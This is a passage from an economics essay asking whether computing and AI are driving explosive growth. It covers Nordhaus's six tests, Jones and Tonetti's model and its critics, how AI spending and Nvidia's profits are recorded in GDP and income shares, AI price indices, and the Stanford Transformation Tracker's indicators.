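Nordhaus asked what the income data should look like if computing were about to cause explosive growth. In his model, the economy has two inputs, labour and information capital, and each input's contribution to growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of income. An input that earns 3 percent of income and grows 30 percent a year adds only 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. Computing's share therefore has to become large before it can cause explosive growth.

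This happens in his model only if the elasticity is above one. Firms then shift so strongly towards information capital that its share approaches 100 percent. Because the economy uses part of its output to make more information capital, growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus ran an example with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 percent a year. Growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passed 80 percent, and it exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, even as labour's share of income approached zero.

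He then compared the model with American data, using six tests:

| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital a growing part of all capital | Yes |
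| Hidden productivity gains outside IT | No |

Even the two positive results suggested that explosive growth was distant. Capital's share of income had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. In Jones and Tonetti's more recent figures, capital's share of private business income rose by about 0.39 points a year between 2000 and 2023, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2120.

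Nordhaus measured information capital as a share of the value of all private capital, not of income or GDP, and found that it would not reach the 80 percent threshold within a century. Most of its growth came from software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently been falling.

He looked for the same pattern in household spending. Across 89 American consumer spending categories since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets. A group of IT products and services was an exception, as its prices fell while its share rose.

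In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson concluded that the data reject four of the six predictions. This is a little stronger than Nordhaus's own 2017 verdict, which rated one of those four as ambiguous. But a model that fits the past badly is also a doubtful guide to what would precede an explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode without the rising capital share that Nordhaus looked for. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, the explosion comes in about 40 years even if capital's share stays near 36 percent, because machines keep spreading to new tasks. A rising share would be good evidence for Nordhaus's mechanism, but a flat one does not rule out an explosion.

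### Would AI break the weak links?

All these estimates rely on data from before AI could do much of a person's job. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts that Jones and Tonetti's model describes past automation but doubts that it is a good guide to AI. He was responding to their January draft, in which accelerating growth made output only 4 percent higher by 2040.

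Coey proposes several changes to the model. It assumes that new ideas improve all machines together, whereas real companies would concentrate their research on whichever tasks were holding production back. It also has no way for AI to improve AI in particular. Because an AI system that does a software engineer's job is closer to an extra worker than to a better tool, he also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. These workers could directly relieve the shortage of human labour, which is the slow-growing input in the model.

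Coey also doubts that numbers estimated from the last 40 years will stay fixed, though his examples concern how research produces ideas, not the elasticity itself. He admits that he has not built the alternative model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model that goes part of the way. According to the paper, Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

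Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, made a more direct criticism in July 2026 after hearing Jones speak. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expects robots to be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He also notes that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, which is too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks.

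Jones and Tonetti have not answered either critic directly, but their faster forecast partly addresses the criticism. In it, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, less than half of what McCluskey expects. Jones also defends the slower pace by noting that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless car won a desert race organised by the US military in 2005. McCluskey thinks that his assumptions about robots would produce his growth rates in Jones and Tonetti's model. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, which estimates of past elasticities cannot settle.

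Even if McCluskey is right about growth, computers' share of income might stay low. He expects weak links to persist after 2030 in things like energy supply rather than human labour. With an elasticity below one, income goes to whatever is scarce. If computers and robots became plentiful while electricity did not, much of the income that workers lost would go to the owners of power plants.

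## How AI spending enters the accounts and what the share misses

A bank can write its own AI software, pay for access to someone else's model or let its staff use a free chatbot. Statisticians record each of these differently, so IT's share of the economy depends on how people pay for AI as well as how much they use. The table shows how five kinds of spending enter the accounts.

| Spending | Investment share | Value-added share | Capital-income share |
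|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chip for an American data centre | Rises by the full price | Rises later, as the data centre sells computing | Rises over the chip's life |
| Firm's payment for access to a model | Unchanged | Rises | Rises, at the supplier |
| Household's subscription | Almost unchanged | Rises | Rises, at the supplier |
| Software a bank writes for itself | Rises | Falls slightly | Rises over the software's life |
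| Free use | Unchanged | Unchanged or slightly lower | Unchanged |

### Five ways to pay for AI

In an example from Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), an American data centre pays a foreign server maker $50,000 for an Nvidia chip inside a server. The whole $50,000 counts as investment, but GDP doesn't rise, because it measures production inside the country and its formula subtracts imports (BEA, 2026), so investment's share of GDP rises. The share compares what businesses buy with what the country makes, and much of what they buy now comes from abroad. Epoch AI found that business spending on computers and net imports of computers had grown almost in step, each to around $400 billion a year.

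Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Federal Reserve economists' estimate that AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 before imports were subtracted, and 0.14 points after. Once the chip is running, the data centre's sales raise the value-added share. At the earlier example's rent of $370 a year for each $1,000 of equipment, the chip would also add $18,500 to capital income in its first year.

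Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $100 for access to a model, which counts as an intermediate purchase. If the insurer's output stays the same, its value added falls by $100, that of the AI company and its suppliers rises by $100, and GDP doesn't change. Most of the gain stays within the IT industries. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) estimates that electricity costs only about 4 percent of the value of AI output. If the insurer cuts wages to cover the $100, income moves from workers to the owners of machines, which is the change Hanson is watching for but which the investment share doesn't capture.

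Carpinelli and colleagues class a household's ChatGPT subscription as consumption, which adds to GDP directly. The AI company's value added rises, and the investment share falls very slightly because GDP is larger.

When a bank's programmers write software for the bank, the investment share rises. But the work also counts toward banking's value added, so the IT industries' share falls slightly. BEA values such software largely by programmers' wages, so if AI lets a bank produce more software with fewer programmers, the bank could appear to invest less.

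The investment share probably also leaves out most of the cost of training AI models. Carpinelli and colleagues class training as research and development (R&D), which BEA's IT investment series excludes. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the computing used for training at about $110 billion in 2025. The chips used for training still count as investment when a company buys them.

Free use produces no sale, so measures based on revenue don't count it. The provider still buys electricity, which lowers its value added. If advertisers pay for the service, their payments are intermediate purchases, like the insurer's.

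### Nvidia's sales and American GDP

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would total $463 billion, nearly 1.5 percent of American GDP. This overstates Nvidia's share of GDP, because about 25 percent of the revenue covered the cost of making the products, and much of that went to foreign manufacturers. After all operating costs, $77.5 billion remained that quarter.

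Some of this profit is earned outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026. Its worldwide total was $141 billion, according to *Segment Information*, a note to the company's accounts. If the US share is still about 85 percent, Nvidia's US operating profit is running at roughly $260 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP.

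Nvidia's revenue doesn't measure American spending on AI either. Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $150 billion of its $216 billion in sales that year, but they may use the chips in other countries. Adding chip sales to spending on data centres would count the chips twice.

Official GDP contains hardly any of that 0.8 percent. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make the chip and sells it to the server maker for $40,000, so $30,000 of the final $50,000 price is American value. BEA subtracts the full $50,000 as an import. It should also add a $30,000 export, but the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it, so American customs never recorded a sale. BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that customs documents lack the necessary information. Taiwan's statisticians leave Nvidia's markup out of their own GDP, as international rules require, so the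 $30,000 is missing from every country's figures.

Epoch AI calculates that the gap has lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Most other companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple, for example, imports its phones at the manufacturer's price and adds its markup in the United States.

Statisticians can also measure the economy by adding up incomes, and that total does include Nvidia's profit. But the value added of all industries has to match GDP, so the value-added share probably misses much of that profit too. An omission of 0.8 points is large for a share that was most recently about 6 percent. In May 2026, BEA began publishing the domestic and imported content of each part of GDP, but Epoch AI notes that such figures rely on the same trade data.

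### Rented AI and the cloud problem

Bontadini and colleagues argue that a payment for model access is rent on capital that the user doesn't own. Suppose an insurer pays $80 in wages, earns $5 from its own computers and software, and spends $15 on cloud-based AI. The official figures show $5 of IT income beside $80 of wages, although the insurer is using $20 worth of IT. The other $15 appears as income of the AI supplier. AI capital therefore looks scarce in the industries that use it and concentrated in the few firms that supply it.

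For the economy as a whole, the two errors roughly cancel unless suppliers earn monopoly profits. Those profits look like income from capital but reflect no additional computing, so the economy-wide share may be too high. Hanson's gauge relies on pay reflecting contribution, so a monopoly in AI would make machines look more productive than they are.

Bontadini and colleagues used American data from 1987 to 2024 to see where IT income was growing. The share of income from software, including software R&D, began to rise sharply in 2017. Much of the rise came from software-producing industries, which make up only about 6 percent of the economy outside farming. When the researchers added cloud payments back to the industries that paid them, the share in the rest of the economy rose appreciably. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so the adjustment doesn't show how far AI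 has spread.

The rise since 2017 also conflicts with the falling IT share that Jones and Tonetti report, and supports the suspicion that their series leaves out much of the income from software.

The cloud problem may also exaggerate the evidence for weak links. Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.39 between software and all other inputs, using data on nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019. They excluded the information industry, so their sample consists of industries that mainly use software rather than produce it, and official figures understate IT income in those industries. By their reasoning, this understatement biases the estimate downwards. The bias was probably small when firms owned most of their computing, but it will grow as they rent more.

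The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, fixes part of this problem. If a firm signs a long contract for cloud hardware reserved for its use and bears the risk of operating it, the hardware now counts as the firm's own investment. A software licence of a year or more also counts as the buyer's asset, even if the software runs in the cloud. The revision does not change the treatment of pay-per-use access to models, which Bontadini and colleagues consider the fastest-growing part of cloud AI spending. Countries will also need time to adopt the new rules, as BEA took five years to implement the previous revision.

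### How fast AI is getting cheaper

AI companies usually charge for model access by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Bontadini and colleagues built two price indices from the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. One tracks the price per token, and the other tracks that price divided by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

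| Index | Change per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Token price | −24.5% | −46% to +6% |
| Capability-adjusted price | −38.5% | −56% to −14% |

The margins are wide because companies kept releasing expensive models alongside cheap ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cost as much per token in August 2025 as GPT-4 had at its launch in 2023, while DeepSeek's R1 had cost 3 percent as much in January 2025. The researchers left R1 and one very expensive model out of the trend and gave six other expensive models a quarter of the normal weight.

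The capability adjustment is also somewhat arbitrary. It treats GPT-5 as 1.75 times as much AI as GPT-4, but the scores have no natural zero, so a different scale would give a different ratio.

Korinek and McKelvey found that prices fell much faster, by about 94 percent a year. They tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given level of performance, rather than the price of each new leading model. A firm that uses AI for the same simple job every year pays prices that fall at roughly that rate, while a firm that always buys the best model saves much less.

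They also estimate that the quality-adjusted output of AI models in use grew about 39-fold a year, while spending on the computing behind it rose about 2.4-fold. This means the price halved about four times a year while the quantity doubled about five times, the pattern Kurzweil expected. They estimate that the AI sector's output minus its purchased inputs and labour grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, about 0.8 percent of American GDP.

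This is weaker support for Kurzweil than it seems. Korinek and McKelvey inferred spending from data centres' electricity use and the rental prices of chips, so their figures include free use and capacity that investors are paying for. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, adds that a twentyfold rise in quality-adjusted output does not necessarily mean a twentyfold rise in value to users, who may gain little from more speed and power beyond a certain point.

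### Software inside cars and hospitals

Kurzweil predicted that whole industries would turn into information technologies, but the value-added share is badly suited to detecting that. Suppose a $40,000 car contains $4,000 worth of software. If the carmaker's own engineers wrote it, all of its value counts as car manufacturing. If the carmaker bought it from a software company, the $4,000 counts towards IT, although the car is the same. Likewise, a hospital that develops its own diagnostic software is still counted as producing health care, so medicine could become mostly computation without changing the official share.

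This defence doesn't apply to Kurzweil's forecast for 2020, which used a narrow definition of IT. It also weakens the broader claim, because if any industry that depends heavily on software counts as IT, the share can rise simply because people relabel industries.

A fairer test is to look at what software earns in every industry. Bontadini and colleagues found a gradual increase outside the software-producing industries, which came from software R&D in manufacturing and in firms that sell research services. This is the kind of change Kurzweil described, but it was modest.

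### A lasting rise or an investment boom?

The recent jump in spending on computers, worth about 0.6 percent of GDP, will last only if the computers earn enough to cover their costs. Suppose spending stays at the higher level, GDP grows 5 percent a year and computers lose 30 percent of their value each year. Businesses would eventually own extra computers worth about 1.7 percent of GDP, which would have to bring in about 0.6 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $200 billion at present. If customers don't pay that much, spending will fall back, as it did after 2000.

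The capital-income share cannot show whether customers are paying enough to cover the cost of the machines. BLS estimates rents from what machines cost their owners, so idle servers would raise the share almost as much as busy ones. Sales of computing are better evidence. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips cost about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rented for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. A fully used rack would pay for itself within a year. But AI companies such as OpenAI rent much of this capacity, partly with investors' money, so high rents could disappear if investors lost confidence.

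*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) gives a reason high spending might last. Each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the one before, but firms benefit only if they keep buying the latest. In that case, investment could stay high for years without computers earning a much larger part of national income.

According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a technology with many uses usually brings better and cheaper products first, then widespread investment and adoption, and finally measurable gains in national productivity. If AI follows this order, a lasting rise in information technology's share of the economy will look much like a temporary boom until the productivity figures improve.

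Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 indicators covering both investment and productivity. Three of them come from Nordhaus's six tests for explosive growth. For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high or low values to persist. They then simulate many paths after 2019 to find the range that ordinary fluctuations would produce.

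A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

The simulated range stays centred on the old trend's value in 2010 rather than rising with the trend. An indicator can therefore eventually count as strong evidence without speeding up, just by continuing to rise at its old pace. The researchers chose this deliberately because they regard a persistent rise as evidence too.

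The readings for information capital on 1 July 2026 were as follows:

| Indicator | Reading | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Continuing its earlier upward trend |

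Like Nordhaus's measure, these are shares of the value of capital, so they can rise while IT's share of the economy stays the same. The strong reading also includes all R&D, including research on new drugs and aircraft engines.

Overall, the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of the 12 indicators were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. The only other strong reading was for capital's share of income, which also continued an old trend.

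One of the neutral indicators avoids the cloud problem. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain, so it doesn't matter whether a firm owns or rents its computers. If machines could make more machines without human work, this share would reach 100 percent. In July it was flat or falling slightly.
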